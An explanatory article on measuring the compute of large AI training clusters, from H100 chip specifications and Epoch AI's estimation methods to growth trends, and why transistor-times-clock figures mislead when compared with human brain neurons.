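# The total compute of large AI training clusters, and how it compares with human thinking

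## What a training cluster is and what there is in it to count

An AI training cluster is a large group of specialised chips connected by a fast network so that they can work on one job. Companies use clusters to train large AI models, such as those behind chatbots, and to run them for users. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) has data on about 500 clusters. Among the leading clusters at the start of 2019, Summit, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, had the most chips, with 27,648. By March 2025, Colossus, built by the company xAI, had 200,000. Sites have grown since, and Epoch AI's *AI data centers* ranks Colossus 2 in Tennessee as the largest in the world.

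People often compare the computing power of a cluster with that of a human brain. The result is usually a single large number, which some people use to argue that humans cannot oversee AI systems, that is, understand, check, correct and stop what the systems do. To judge this argument, we first need to know what the number measures.

### Inside the chip

Most of the chips are graphics processing units, or GPUs. Engineers first designed GPUs to draw images, which means repeating the same simple arithmetic over millions of pixels at once, and neural networks need similar arithmetic. The H100, which NVIDIA introduced in 2022, is still called a GPU, but in the version for large servers only 2 of its 66 groups of processors can do graphics work (NVIDIA, 2022).

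The smallest working part of a chip is the transistor, a switch that an electrical signal opens or closes. A few transistors make a logic gate, and thousands of them make a circuit that can multiply two numbers. Many others store data, move it around the chip or control the other circuits instead of doing arithmetic. The H100 design has about 80 billion transistors on a piece of silicon roughly 28 millimetres square.

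A clock signal keeps all these switches in step. Each tick is a clock cycle, and at 1.83 gigahertz there are 1.83 billion cycles a second, each lasting a little over half a nanosecond. The amount of work done in a cycle depends on the circuit. The H100 has 132 processor blocks, each with general-purpose circuits, which handle numbers one at a time, and "tensor cores", which multiply small tables of numbers in one go. In one cycle, a block's tensor cores carry out 4,096 operations on 16-bit numbers, while its general-purpose circuits carry out 256 operations on 32-bit numbers (Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues, 2026, *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale*).

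Computation is usually measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is one addition or multiplication of numbers with a fractional part. Nearly all the arithmetic in training or running a modern AI model consists of multiplying matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. Multiplying a table with M rows and K columns by one with K rows and N columns gives a table with M × N entries. Each entry takes K multiplications and about as many additions, so the whole calculation takes about 2 × M × N × K FLOP. Multiplying two 1,000 by 1,000 tables therefore takes about two billion FLOP.

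A FLOP count is the total number of operations, however long they take, while FLOP/s is a rate, the number of operations per second. The abbreviations are easy to mix up. Pedersen and colleagues write "FLOPs" for a count and "FLOP/s" for a rate, whereas NVIDIA uses "teraFLOPS" in its specifications for trillions of operations per second. A three-month training run lasts nearly eight million seconds, so anyone who takes the rate for the total will be wrong by that factor.

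### Number precision

A rate in FLOP/s also depends on how precisely the chip stores its numbers. Pilz and colleagues compare lower precision to writing "$15 billion" instead of giving the amount to the last cent. The short form loses detail but takes less room. Computers store numbers in bits (zeros and ones), so a 16-bit number takes twice as much room as an 8-bit number. Eight bits allow only 256 patterns. The H100's 8-bit formats use one bit for the sign and divide the other seven between the size of the number and its digits.

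Neural networks work well with such rough numbers if engineers take some care over where they use them. Developers mostly trained models with 32-bit numbers until the 2010s, moved to 16-bit numbers late in that decade and now seem to be moving to 8-bit ones. On the H100, 8-bit numbers take up half the memory of 16-bit numbers, and the tensor cores process them twice as fast. The same chip therefore has several rates, and a FLOP/s figure given without its precision is ambiguous by a factor of two or more. Pilz and colleagues note that developers usually do not report the precision they trained their models with, so it is often hard to find out.

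### Memory and the network

A chip has to fetch numbers from memory before it can calculate with them, so slow data movement can leave its arithmetic circuits idle. The H100 has 80 gigabytes of fast memory in stacks beside the processor, and much smaller stores on the processor itself for data it reuses often. According to NVIDIA, the main memory can deliver 3.35 terabytes a second. At that rate, the chip takes about 24 milliseconds to read its whole main memory once, during which its clock ticks more than 40 million times.

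Memory also limits which models fit on a chip. Llama 2 70B, a language model from Meta, has 70 billion adjustable numbers. At 16 bits (two bytes) each, they take up 140 gigabytes, which is more than one H100 can hold. At 8 bits each, they take up 70 gigabytes and would fit with little room left. Larger models have to be spread over many chips, which must constantly exchange intermediate results.

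The network carries that traffic. Servers typically hold four or eight H100s, and each chip can exchange data with the others in its server at up to 900 gigabytes a second, about a quarter of the speed of its own memory. Traffic between servers usually runs over slower links, such as InfiniBand, a networking standard from supercomputing. NVIDIA projected in 2022 that extending the faster links across servers would in some cases triple the performance of very large jobs, with the same chips and the same rated FLOP/s.

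### Training a model and running it

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, and a fixed procedure for combining them with an input. It takes in and produces text as tokens, units of about three quarters of an English word. The parameters are random when training starts. The cluster runs text through the model, which predicts each next token, and compares the predictions with the actual text. It then calculates which small change to each parameter would have reduced the error, and makes those changes. This cycle repeats over trillions of tokens, often for weeks or months, and uses much or all of the cluster. The model's training compute is the total number of FLOP used in this process.

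Unlike in training, the parameters stay fixed when a finished model runs, and the model produces its answer one token at a time, each depending on the tokens before it. One running copy needs only a small part of a cluster, so the hardware that trained the model can afterwards run a great many copies at once, each on its own stream of text. People who compare "the cluster" with a brain do not always specify whether they mean a cluster training one model or a cluster running many copies.

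### A cluster of 100,000 H100s

A cluster of 100,000 H100s makes a convenient example. Companies were building systems of this size by 2024, and the chip's specifications are public. The figures that people usually take for each chip are these:

| Quantity | Figure per chip | Qualification |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 80 billion | Applies to the full design, part of which is inactive in the product |
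| Clock rate | about 1.8 GHz | A maximum for 16-bit and 8-bit matrix work |
| Memory | 80 GB | Another version, the H100 NVL, has 94 GB |
| Power limit | 700 W | Covers the chip and its memory, not the rest of the site |

NVIDIA's own documents confirm the figures for transistors, memory and power. Its white paper on the H100 lists all three for the SXM version, the one for large servers, and its current product page still gives 80 gigabytes and "up to 700W". The count of 80 billion transistors covers all 144 processor blocks in the full design, but the SXM version uses only 132 of them, so a twelfth of the blocks contribute nothing to the chip's output.

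The clock rate is harder to establish. NVIDIA's white paper marked it as "Not Finalized". Pedersen and colleagues at NVIDIA put the maximum at 1,830 megahertz for tensor-core work on 16-bit and 8-bit numbers and at 1,980 megahertz for other work. Lockwood's *Peak FLOPS* derives NVIDIA's published 16-bit rate from a clock of 1,830 megahertz, which is good evidence that this is the relevant figure. It is still a maximum, because the chip lowers its clock when it gets too hot or draws too much power. Pedersen and colleagues report swings of hundreds of megahertz several times a second.

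A site needs much more than 700 watts of power per chip. Pilz and colleagues roughly double the chip's wattage to account for ordinary processors, network switches and storage, then add about 10% for cooling and electrical losses in a 2025 data centre.

### Neurons, synapses and spikes

The brain's neurons are cells that receive signals and pass them on. Fine branches called dendrites collect signals from other neurons, and a long fibre called the axon carries each neuron's own signal away. The axon ends in synapses, junctions where one cell releases chemicals that change the voltage of the next. Each change is small and lasts roughly 30 milliseconds, as *EEG in Education* explains. If enough of them add up, the receiving neuron fires a spike, a brief electrical pulse that travels down its axon and acts on other neurons. Synapses differ in strength, and much of learning consists of changing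 those strengths, so people often liken synapses, rather than neurons, to a model's parameters.

The usual estimate for neurons is about 86 billion. Estimates for synapses vary more. *Evolutionary Trajectories of Consciousness* gives about 10<sup>14</sup>, or a hundred trillion, while Aberlin, in *Special Delivery*, gives a quadrillion, ten times as many. Multiplying about 100 billion neurons by 10,000 connections each gives the higher figure, but 10,000 is closer to a maximum than an average.

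Neurons fire about once a second or less on average. A single cell can fire a hundred times a second or more in a burst, but most neurons are silent most of the time. Nobody has recorded every neuron in a human brain at once, so researchers infer the average from small samples and from the energy each spike uses.

The brain runs on about 20 watts. An adult at rest uses roughly 100 watts, and the brain's share of that can be estimated from its oxygen use. *Evolutionary neuroeconomic adaptations of fast-spiking neurons in the human neocortex* reports that the brain takes nearly 20% of the body's oxygen, though it makes up about 2% of body mass.

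The neuron count has recently come into doubt. Before 2009 textbooks gave 100 billion, a figure with no clear study behind it. Researchers then used a new method, breaking brain tissue down into an even suspension of cell nuclei and counting the nuclei in small samples, and got an average of 86.1 billion neurons. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, pointed out that this average comes from only four brains, all male, so the 95% confidence interval for the population average runs from about 73 to 99 billion. The only other study he found used the same method on the brains of five elderly women and got an average of 67 billion, with a range of about 61 to 73 billion. Differences in age, sex and brain weight might account for some of the gap, but Goriely found no clear explanation and suggested that one or both laboratories may have made systematic errors.

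Lent (2025), in *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons*, defended the established figure, although his own group had produced the lower count. He stressed the difficulty of working with human brains after death, and he too advised caution in using such estimates. Goriely is right that nine brains cannot support a figure as exact as 86 billion. But the dispute matters little for a comparison with a cluster, because the top of his range is about 1.6 times the bottom, whereas the common synapse figures differ by a factor of ten.

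The choice of which neurons to count matters more. Only about 16 billion neurons are in the cerebral cortex, the part of the brain that scientists associate most closely with reasoning. Dividing by the cortex alone gives a ratio about five times higher than dividing by the whole brain.

### The calculation and the conclusion

A popular version of the comparison multiplies the number of chips by the transistors on each and the clock rate, then divides by the number of neurons in a brain times their firing rate. A more careful version divides the cluster's FLOP/s by an estimate of the FLOP/s needed to match a brain, although such estimates differ by several orders of magnitude. People read either result as the number of times by which the machine out-thinks a person, which easily leads to the claim that no human could follow, let alone control, what runs on the cluster.

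The claim holds only if the numerator and denominator measure the same thing, and it is not obvious that counts of transistors and neurons do. The claim also depends on the assumptions that more operations mean more or faster thought, and that a person overseeing a machine must match it operation for operation.

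## Estimating a cluster's computing rate from its chips

The more careful comparison with a brain starts from a cluster's rate in FLOP/s. Companies seldom publish that rate, so outsiders must estimate it from the hardware. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which documents the research organisation's database of large AI data centres, explains in detail how to do this. The calculation is short if researchers know which chips a site has, but otherwise they may have to start by counting cooling fans in satellite images.

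### Sites with known chips

If the number and type of chips are known, one multiplication is enough:

performance = number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip

The peak rate comes from the chip's data sheet. Epoch AI uses the peak rate for 8-bit floating-point numbers because, as far as its researchers know, most frontier training runs now use them. For the H100 this is 1.979 × 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s, so a cluster of 100,000 H100s has a peak rate of about 2.0 × 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP/s. At 16 bits each chip runs half as fast, and the cluster's peak is about 9.9 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP/s.

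The 16-bit figure also follows from the design of the chip. Each chip has 132 processor blocks, and each block performs 4,096 operations per clock cycle at 1.83 billion cycles a second. Multiplying these gives 9.89 × 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP/s per chip, which is half the 8-bit rate, as expected. Pilz and colleagues put Colossus, with its 200,000 chips, at 2.0 × 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP/s at 16 bits. That implies about 1.0 × 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP/s for a cluster of 100,000 chips, which agrees with the per-chip calculation. All these figures are theoretical maximums, and a real job reaches only a fraction of them, known as utilisation.

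Different sites use different chips, so a plain chip count is a poor way to compare them. Epoch AI's database converts every site into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would have the same peak 8-bit rate:

H100-equivalents = performance / (1.979 × 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s)

NVIDIA's B200, a successor to the H100, has a peak rate of about 5.0 × 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s at 8 bits, so one B200 counts as roughly 2.5 H100-equivalents.

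H100-equivalents measure only peak arithmetic. Two sites with the same number of them can have different memory and networks, and may train the same model at different speeds. Comparisons also depend on the numerical precision used. Pilz and colleagues put the American systems in their data at 850,000 H100-equivalents and the Chinese ones at 110,000, a ratio of nearly eight. They also give FLOP/s figures, which appear to be 16-bit rates, of 9.1 × 10<sup>20</sup> and 1.9 × 10<sup>20</sup>, a ratio of nearly five. A likely reason for the difference is that many of the Chinese systems use chips with no faster 8-bit mode, which count for less when measured against the H100's 8-bit rate.

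### How data sheets and chip names mislead

NVIDIA normally advertises a rate "with sparsity", which assumes that half the numbers in a table are zeros arranged in a regular pattern, so the chip can skip them and finish in half the time. Training runs generally do not use this feature, so Epoch AI halves the advertised figure. The H100's data sheet gives 3.958 × 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s at 8 bits, and using that figure unhalved would give the example cluster 4.0 × 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP/s instead of 2.0 × 10<sup>20</sup>. Dividing a newer chip's advertised rate by the H100's rate without sparsity makes the same mistake.

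The name "GB200" causes another twofold error. Strictly, a GB200 is a module that contains two B200 GPUs. NVIDIA's GB200 NVL72 server rack holds 36 of these modules, or 72 GPUs. In the experience of Epoch AI's researchers, people in the industry who speak of "50,000 GB200 NVL72 chips" usually mean 50,000 GPUs, but a reader can easily think they mean 100,000.

This happened with Stargate Abilene, a site in Texas that Oracle equips and OpenAI uses. heise online's *OpenAI, Oracle and Meta in the race for the largest gigawatt supercomputers* gave its planned size as 400,000 GB200 boards, or 800,000 GPUs, while R&D World gave 400,000 GPUs. Both reported a power supply of 1.2 gigawatts, so the lower count must be right. Lockwood gives the rated power of a GB200 NVL72 rack as 140 kilowatts, or about 1.9 kilowatts per GPU. The racks alone, before cooling, would therefore need nearly 1.6 gigawatts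 for 800,000 GPUs, but less than 0.8 gigawatts for 400,000.

### Sites with unknown chips

For most sites, nobody outside the company knows the chip count. In these cases, Epoch AI's researchers estimate the power available to the computers and calculate how many chips it could run.

Analysts first have to find the site, using news reports, building permits and satellite images. AI data centres produce so much heat that most have large cooling units on the roof or around the building. Rows of backup generators and a nearby electrical substation also help tell them apart from warehouses.

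The researchers then identify the type of cooling and count the units. They have fitted a statistical model to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, which estimates how much heat a unit can remove from features such as the number and diameter of its fans. The next step is:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units / cooling overhead

IT power is the electrical capacity for the computing equipment. The division is needed because the cooling also removes heat from power supplies and lighting. To get the power of the whole facility, the researchers multiply IT power by peak power usage effectiveness (PUE). They assume a peak PUE of 1.2 for very large cloud companies such as Google and Amazon and 1.4 for others, unless they have better evidence about the site.

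IT power then gives the number of chips:

number of chips = IT power / (chip power × server overhead × IT overhead)

The server overhead accounts for the ordinary processors, memory and networking inside the AI servers. The IT overhead, which Epoch AI sets at 1.14, accounts for the computing equipment outside them. Together they come to 1.74 for the GB200 NVL72, a factor the researchers also use for servers from other makers.

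The example cluster's 100,000 H100s draw up to 70 megawatts at 700 watts each. Multiplying by the factor of 1.74, which is only approximate for the H100, gives about 122 megawatts of IT power. A peak PUE of 1.2 to 1.4 raises this to about 146 to 171 megawatts for the whole facility. Pilz and colleagues estimated about 300 megawatts for Colossus with twice as many chips, or about 150 megawatts per 100,000 chips, which is within this range.

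The formula uses the power of one chip, so the researchers must also know which chip the site uses. If no one has disclosed it, they infer it from their estimates of which chips each company owned at the time, assuming that chips start work about three months after their sale. They would assume B200s for a Microsoft site that opened by the second quarter of 2025, and a mixture of the sixth and seventh generations of the TPU, Google's own AI chip, for a Google site that opened in early 2026. They leave out ownership estimates that come from the study of data centres, to avoid circular reasoning.

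Misidentifying the chip can throw off the estimate more than misreading the cooling. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates 79 megawatts of IT power for each of three buildings that opened between 2024 and 2026. The first adds 40,000 H100-equivalents, the second 48,000 and the third 111,000, because later chips do far more arithmetic per watt.

### Colossus 2, from chillers to chips

SpaceXAI's (formerly xAI's) Colossus 2 in Memphis is a good test because the company later disclosed what its first cluster there contained. According to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, a September 2025 satellite image shows 121 air-cooled chillers, enough to support about 200 megawatts, or 1.65 megawatts per chiller.

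If the 200-megawatt figure were the only evidence, we could estimate the site's computing rate from the power each GPU needs. A GB200 rack needs about 1.94 kilowatts per GPU, or about 2.2 kilowatts after multiplying by the IT overhead of 1.14. If the 200 megawatts are all IT power, they could run about 90,000 GPUs. At roughly 2.5 H100-equivalents per GPU, the site would have about 228,000 H100-equivalents.

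SpaceX's share prospectus lists "approximately 110,000 GB200 processors" and about 210 megawatts of "compute power". Epoch AI takes the 210 megawatts to mean the power of the GPU servers. That comes to 1.9 kilowatts per processor, close to the rack's rated power per GPU, so "processor" must mean a single GPU. Multiplying the 210 megawatts by 1.14 gives 239 megawatts of IT power, and the 110,000 GPUs amount to 278,000 H100-equivalents. The estimate from the chillers alone is therefore 18% too low. Part of the gap may be due to timing, since the image was taken about six weeks before the cluster is thought to have started work.

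### How far the estimates can be trusted

An error of 18% is typical of the comparisons Epoch AI reports. When the researchers had another estimate, such as one from a known chip count, the cooling model gave between 77% and 118% of it. In two cases they knew the true cooling capacity, and the model was almost exactly right. One was a Google building in Omaha with seven cooling towers. The model gave 210.5 megawatts, and the water flow in a permit document implied nearly the same capacity.

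These results somewhat overstate the model's accuracy, because the researchers adjusted it using the same reference data. Manufacturers' specifications suggest that a unit's true capacity could be anywhere from half to twice the prediction, depending on how the operator runs it. Cooling capacity also differs from IT power. The estimate of 79 megawatts for each Omaha building is far below 210.5 megawatts, so either Google installed much more cooling than its computers need or the researchers gave other evidence more weight.

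Epoch AI judges that 80% of its IT power estimates lie within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. An estimate of 500 megawatts would then mean an 80% chance that the true value is between about 360 and 700 megawatts. For the largest sites, which get the most attention, Epoch AI expects its estimates of computing capacity to be within a factor of 1.3 in 80% of cases, and its opening dates to be within three months.

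Some errors are larger. When the researchers first analysed Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, they mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and got 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size. Other sites have no visible cooling equipment to count. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* describes one, an Amazon site in Indiana, where the estimate relies on regulatory filings, third-party reports and the efficiency of Amazon's chips.

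The best safeguard is to use several kinds of evidence. For Stargate Abilene, the researchers had six estimates of facility power from sources such as company reports, cooling and chips. The estimates ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts per building, and the researchers settled on 147. This uncertainty matters little when comparing a cluster with a brain, because estimates for the brain are much more uncertain.

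### How fast the largest systems have grown

Pilz and colleagues measured the growth from 2019 to early 2025. They searched company announcements, lists of supercomputers and the web for systems at least 1% as fast as the leading system of the time, and found about 500. To measure the trend among the fastest systems, they used the 57 that ranked in the world's top ten when they opened.

The peak 16-bit rate of these leading systems grew by a factor of 2.5 a year, doubling every nine months. The number of chips and the rate per chip contributed about equally, each growing by a factor of 1.6 a year. Power needs and hardware costs doubled roughly every year. The peak rate of companies' leading systems grew by a factor of 2.7 a year, compared with 1.9 for those of governments and universities. The data cover only 10–20% of the computing capacity that existed, and government systems are probably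 better represented than company ones because governments publish more.

Epoch AI has since tracked the computing capacity of the largest single site in H100-equivalents. Colossus reached 100,000 in September 2024 and 200,000 in February 2025. New Carlisle took the record with 300,000 in June 2025 and had about 690,000 by March 2026. A trend line through the ten records up to May 2026 rises by a factor of 3.3 a year, doubling every seven months.

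The trend is fitted to only ten data points, each of them uncertain. When the researchers varied the sizes and dates at random within their margins of error, 90% of the resulting trends showed growth of between 2.3 and 5.1 times a year, which means doubling every five to ten months. The slower growth that Pilz and colleagues found falls within this range, and much of the difference comes from how they counted. When they looked at company systems and rated each chip at its fastest precision, they found growth of 3.0 times a year.

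By November 2026 Colossus 2 held the record, with about 1.11 million H100-equivalents from about 440,000 GPUs, according to Epoch AI. The GPUs came in three groups: the first 110,000, another 110,000, and at least 220,000 more that the prospectus described as the next phase of expansion. Epoch AI reasonably inferred that the last group, half of the total, was running by June 2026 because the site had enough cooling and electricity for it.

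New Carlisle is larger than Colossus 2 by power. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* lists 1,037 megawatts of IT power for New Carlisle and 946 for Colossus 2. New Carlisle has only 818,000 H100-equivalents, because its Amazon Trainium2 chips do less 8-bit arithmetic per watt than NVIDIA's newer GPUs.

### Planned chips and running chips

Companies usually announce the final size of a site, but they build it in stages over several years. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* estimates 446,000 H100-equivalents in operation and projects ten times as many, 4.5 million, for 2028. Meta's Hyperion in Louisiana was still under construction in September 2026, with nothing running, while Epoch AI's *Meta Hyperion* projected 4.1 million H100-equivalents for early 2028. Comparisons with a brain that are based on these projections describe hardware that does not yet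 exist and may never be built as planned. For example, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* reports that OpenAI withdrew from a planned expansion at Abilene after construction had begun.

Even projections a few months ahead can be badly wrong. The table compares Epoch AI's June 2026 projections with its latest estimates of what was running. The latest estimates come from its pages on individual sites, including *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, *Meta Prometheus* and *Amazon Madison Mega Site*, and from the change log in its *AI data centers updates*.

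| Site | Projection in June 2026 (H100-equivalents) | Latest estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | 1.1 million by July 2026 | 1.11 million, reached in June |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | 1.0 million by November 2026 | 1.02 million, a quarter of it unconfirmed |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | 820,000 by late June 2026 | 818,000, reached in October |
| Lake Mariner | 270,000 by the end of October 2026 | 293,000, reached on time |
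| Meta Prometheus, Ohio | 1.0 million by October 2026 | 536,000 in early October |
| Amazon Madison, Mississippi | 510,000 by September 2026 | 214,000, with the rest expected in early 2028 |

Abilene shows how hard it can be to tell planned capacity from running capacity. The site has eight buildings of 103 megawatts each. In September 2026 Oracle told investors that it had delivered six of them, which is good evidence for 764,000 H100-equivalents. Oracle gave no date for the other two. Epoch AI assumed that they opened on 1 November, because in March the eighth building looked roughly as the third had about seven months before it opened.

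In June the researchers estimated that Prometheus had 760,000 H100-equivalents, which gave it the record for May, but their October estimate is almost a third lower. The earlier figure was probably too high. Dropping it from the series of records changes the trend little, since New Carlisle already had about 690,000 H100-equivalents in March.

Another candidate for late 2026 was QTS Cedar Rapids, which was projected to reach 990,000 H100-equivalents by mid-November. In October the researchers cut its projected final size from 3.7 million to 2.3 million.

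### From one chip to the world's stock

Reports about "AI compute" may refer to one cluster, a site, everything a company uses, or all the chips in the world. The next table lists peak 8-bit rates for each, which differ enormously.

| What is counted | H100-equivalents | FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
| One H100 | 1 | 2.0 × 10<sup>15</sup> |
| The example cluster | 100,000 | 2.0 × 10<sup>20</sup> |
| Colossus 2, November 2026 | 1.11 million | 2.2 × 10<sup>21</sup> |
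| All the chips OpenAI used, December 2025 | about 1.7 million | 3.4 × 10<sup>21</sup> |
| AI chips sold worldwide through 2025 | about 20 million | 4.0 × 10<sup>22</sup> |

The company figure comes from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), which gives a 90% interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million for OpenAI. Google DeepMind follows with 1.58 million and Anthropic with 1.19 million, also with wide intervals. These totals include the chips a developer uses, whoever owns them. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their chips, so adding their totals to the number of chips cloud companies own would count many chips twice.

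Estimates of the world's stock of AI chips come from sales. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) put deliveries at roughly 15 million H100-equivalents by late 2025, and Epoch AI later estimated that companies had sold 20.2 million by the end of that year. The example cluster is about 0.5% of the later figure. Most of the stock is hard to locate, and the sites Epoch AI had found held only 26% of it in March 2026. By December, Epoch AI estimated that share at 46%, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%.

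A single training run may also use only part of a site's total computing power. Epoch AI counts buildings as one site if they are close together, usually within 10 kilometres, and share an owner or operator, whether or not a network connects them. Colossus 2 has three users: SpaceXAI, Anthropic and the coding software company Cursor. Even a site's only user may run several jobs at once and use some of the chips to answer questions from the public. In 2025 OpenAI divided its computing power about evenly between research and serving users, and in 2024 most of its research computing went to experiments rather than final training runs.

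Pilz and colleagues compared the largest company systems with the largest known training runs between 2019 and 2025. The systems consistently had about ten times the performance that the runs required, even after allowing for 40% utilisation. Assuming that the whole of the largest site was training one model would therefore have overstated the hardware used to train it about tenfold. A run could also be larger than a site if a developer linked several campuses for one job. Developers have linked campuses this way, but so far only for runs smaller than the largest ones.

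## Why transistor counts do not measure computation

The popular comparison with a brain starts from transistors instead of rated FLOP/s. For the example cluster, the calculation is:

100,000 chips × 80 billion transistors = 8 × 10<sup>15</sup> transistors

8 × 10<sup>15</sup> transistors × 1.8 billion cycles a second = about 1.4 × 10<sup>25</sup> per second

Both inputs are reasonable, but it is not clear what there are 1.4 × 10<sup>25</sup> of.

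In most circuits, a transistor turns on or off at most about once per clock cycle. The product is therefore a rough upper limit on switchings, reached if every transistor in the cluster switched in every cycle at full clock rate. It does not count calculations, because a single switch cannot add or multiply anything. It also does not depend on how the transistors are connected. If a chip's 80 billion transistors were wired at random, the product would be the same, although the chip could compute nothing useful.

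The cluster's peak rate at 16 bits is about 9.9 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP/s, roughly 150,000 times smaller than the product. The gap is large because each operation takes thousands of transistors, most transistors do something other than arithmetic, and most do not switch in a given cycle.

### Where the transistors are

NVIDIA does not publish a breakdown of the H100's 80 billion transistors, so any breakdown is an estimate. *DICE* (2026), which proposes a different kind of GPU, notes that public area breakdowns of commercial GPUs are limited, and relies partly on photographs of the bare silicon to compare its design with existing products.

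The most important circuits for AI are the multiply-add units in the tensor cores. Each multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running total, which counts as two FLOP. A processor block performs 4,096 operations per cycle at 16 bits, or 2,048 multiply-adds. If each unit completes one multiply-add per cycle, the chip's 132 blocks need about 270,000 units.

Engineers measure the size of arithmetic circuits in two-input gates of about four transistors each. *Towards Cheaper Inference in Deep Networks with Lower Bit-Width Accumulators* (2024) gives formulas for the number of gates in each part of a multiply-add unit. For 16-bit inputs and a 32-bit running total, the formulas give a total of about 3,100 gates. This total excludes registers, which hold numbers between steps.

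Complete hardware designs are larger. *MiniFloat-NN and ExSdotp* (2022) describes an open-source arithmetic module designed down to a detailed chip layout. The module occupies the area of 44,500 gates and contains four 16-bit multiply-add circuits and four 8-bit ones. Each 16-bit circuit therefore takes at most about 11,000 gates, even if the four of them fill the whole area.

A middle value of 5,000 gates, or 20,000 transistors, per unit gives 5.4 billion transistors for all 270,000 units, about 7% of the chip's total. The low and high gate counts give 4% and 15%. The share is similar in the open-source design, where the arithmetic modules take up about 8% of the area of a group of eight processor cores.

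Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, judge the share to be higher, with at least a third of the H100's circuitry serving 16-bit multiplication. They give no breakdown, and the figure makes sense only if it includes the circuits that supply the multipliers with data and instructions. They roughly estimate that a bare 16-bit multiplier takes 4,800 transistors, which would put all the multipliers together at under 2% of the chip.

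Several other parts of the chip take up as much room as the multiply-add units:

- **On-chip memory.** The full H100 design has a shared cache of 60 megabytes, and each of its 144 processor blocks has 512 kilobytes of registers and local cache. That makes 132 megabytes. The usual cell for this kind of memory has six transistors per bit, so the cells alone need about 6.6 billion transistors, or 8% of the total.
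- **Arithmetic for other purposes.** The H100 has 8,448 general-purpose units for 64-bit numbers, which scientists use in simulations and AI developers hardly use at all. *A Hardware Evaluation Framework for Large Language Model Inference* (2023) puts a 64-bit unit at about 685,000 transistors. If the H100's units are of that size, they take up another 7%.
- **Links to the main memory.** The same framework models the A100, the H100's predecessor. On its figures, the controllers and electrical connections for the A100's five memory stacks cover about a tenth of the chip.
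- **Control and internal traffic.** Connections between processor blocks and similar overheads cover about 7% of the A100 in this model.

The framework also shows that a chip's size can be a poor guide to its speed. One simulation tested a version of the A100 with a quarter of the arithmetic capability but the same caches and main memory. The smaller chip needed 58% of the original area. It took 3.25 times as long to process a prompt, but only 0.1% longer to generate each token of the answer. Generating a token involves little arithmetic for each number the chip fetches from memory, so most of the original chip's extra circuits sat idle during this step.

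### How many transistors can switch at once

We can use an H100's power limit to test whether all its transistors could switch in every cycle. If they did, there would be about 1.4 × 10<sup>20</sup> switchings a second. The chip may draw up to 700 watts, or 700 joules a second, which would leave about 5 × 10<sup>-18</sup> joules for each switching.

Real circuits need much more energy. Ho and colleagues collected published values for the energy needed to switch a logic gate, which range from 10<sup>-16</sup> to 10<sup>-13</sup> joules. Even the lowest value is 20 times the energy available per transistor in each cycle. A gate with four transistors has four times that energy available, so at the lowest value about 20% of the gates could switch in a cycle. At the highest value, the share would be far below 1%.

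Even 20% is too high, because the gates do not use all 700 watts. Some of the power runs the main memory, some leaks through transistors that are not switching, and a large part charges the wires between the gates. Ho and colleagues cite a 2004 study that attributed roughly half of a microprocessor's switching power to its wires, and they think the share has grown since.

The power needed to charge the wires provides a second check on how many transistors can switch in each cycle. By Ho and colleagues' reckoning, 700 watts at about one volt can charge only 24 nanometres of wire per transistor in each cycle if all the transistors switch. The H100's transistors are about 100 nanometres apart on average, so that much wire would not reach from one to the next. If a tenth of them switch, each can charge 240 nanometres, which is much more realistic. A lower voltage would relax the limit somewhat,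 but not enough for every transistor to switch.

Ho and colleagues give about 10% as a typical share for practical chips, and both checks are compatible with that figure. At that share, about 8 billion transistors in an H100 switch in each cycle, and the transistors in the example cluster switch at most about 1.4 × 10<sup>24</sup> times a second, a tenth of the popular product. The true share varies with the job and the numbers being processed, because few transistors switch in a circuit that receives the same bits twice in a row.

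Switching a transistor with 5 × 10<sup>-18</sup> joules is physically possible. According to Ho and colleagues, the minimum for a reliable switch of the present type is between 3 × 10<sup>-20</sup> and 10<sup>-18</sup> joules. The 10% figure therefore describes today's chips, not a permanent limit.

Circuits also sit idle while they wait for data. The online essay *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* reports that on an A100 GPU, reading the nearest cache takes about 30 clock cycles and reading the larger shared cache takes 200 to 350. A GPU can hide much of this delay by working on other data in the meantime, but only if the job provides enough independent work.

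Energy use also shows that arithmetic is a small part of what the chip does. At its peak 16-bit rate, an H100 running at 700 watts uses about 0.7 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per FLOP. Ho and colleagues put the operation itself at around 0.15 picojoules, about a fifth of that. *FPnew* (2020) reports a similar proportion for a small open-source processor: a 32-bit multiply-add takes 3.9 picojoules in the arithmetic unit, while the whole system uses about 22 picojoules per cycle. The rest mostly goes into fetching instructions and moving data.

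### From transistors to operations

We can also ask how many transistors stand behind each operation. Multiplying an H100's transistors by its clock rate of 1.83 gigahertz and dividing by its peak 16-bit rate gives:

(8 × 10<sup>10</sup> × 1.83 × 10<sup>9</sup>) / (9.89 × 10<sup>14</sup>) = about 148,000 transistor-cycles per FLOP

A transistor-cycle is one transistor present for one clock cycle, whether or not it switches. The chip has 80 billion transistors and can perform roughly 541,000 operations per cycle, which works out to about 148,000 transistor-cycles per operation. The clock rate doesn't affect this ratio because it scales transistor-cycles per second and operations per second equally. Ho and colleagues obtain the same figure.

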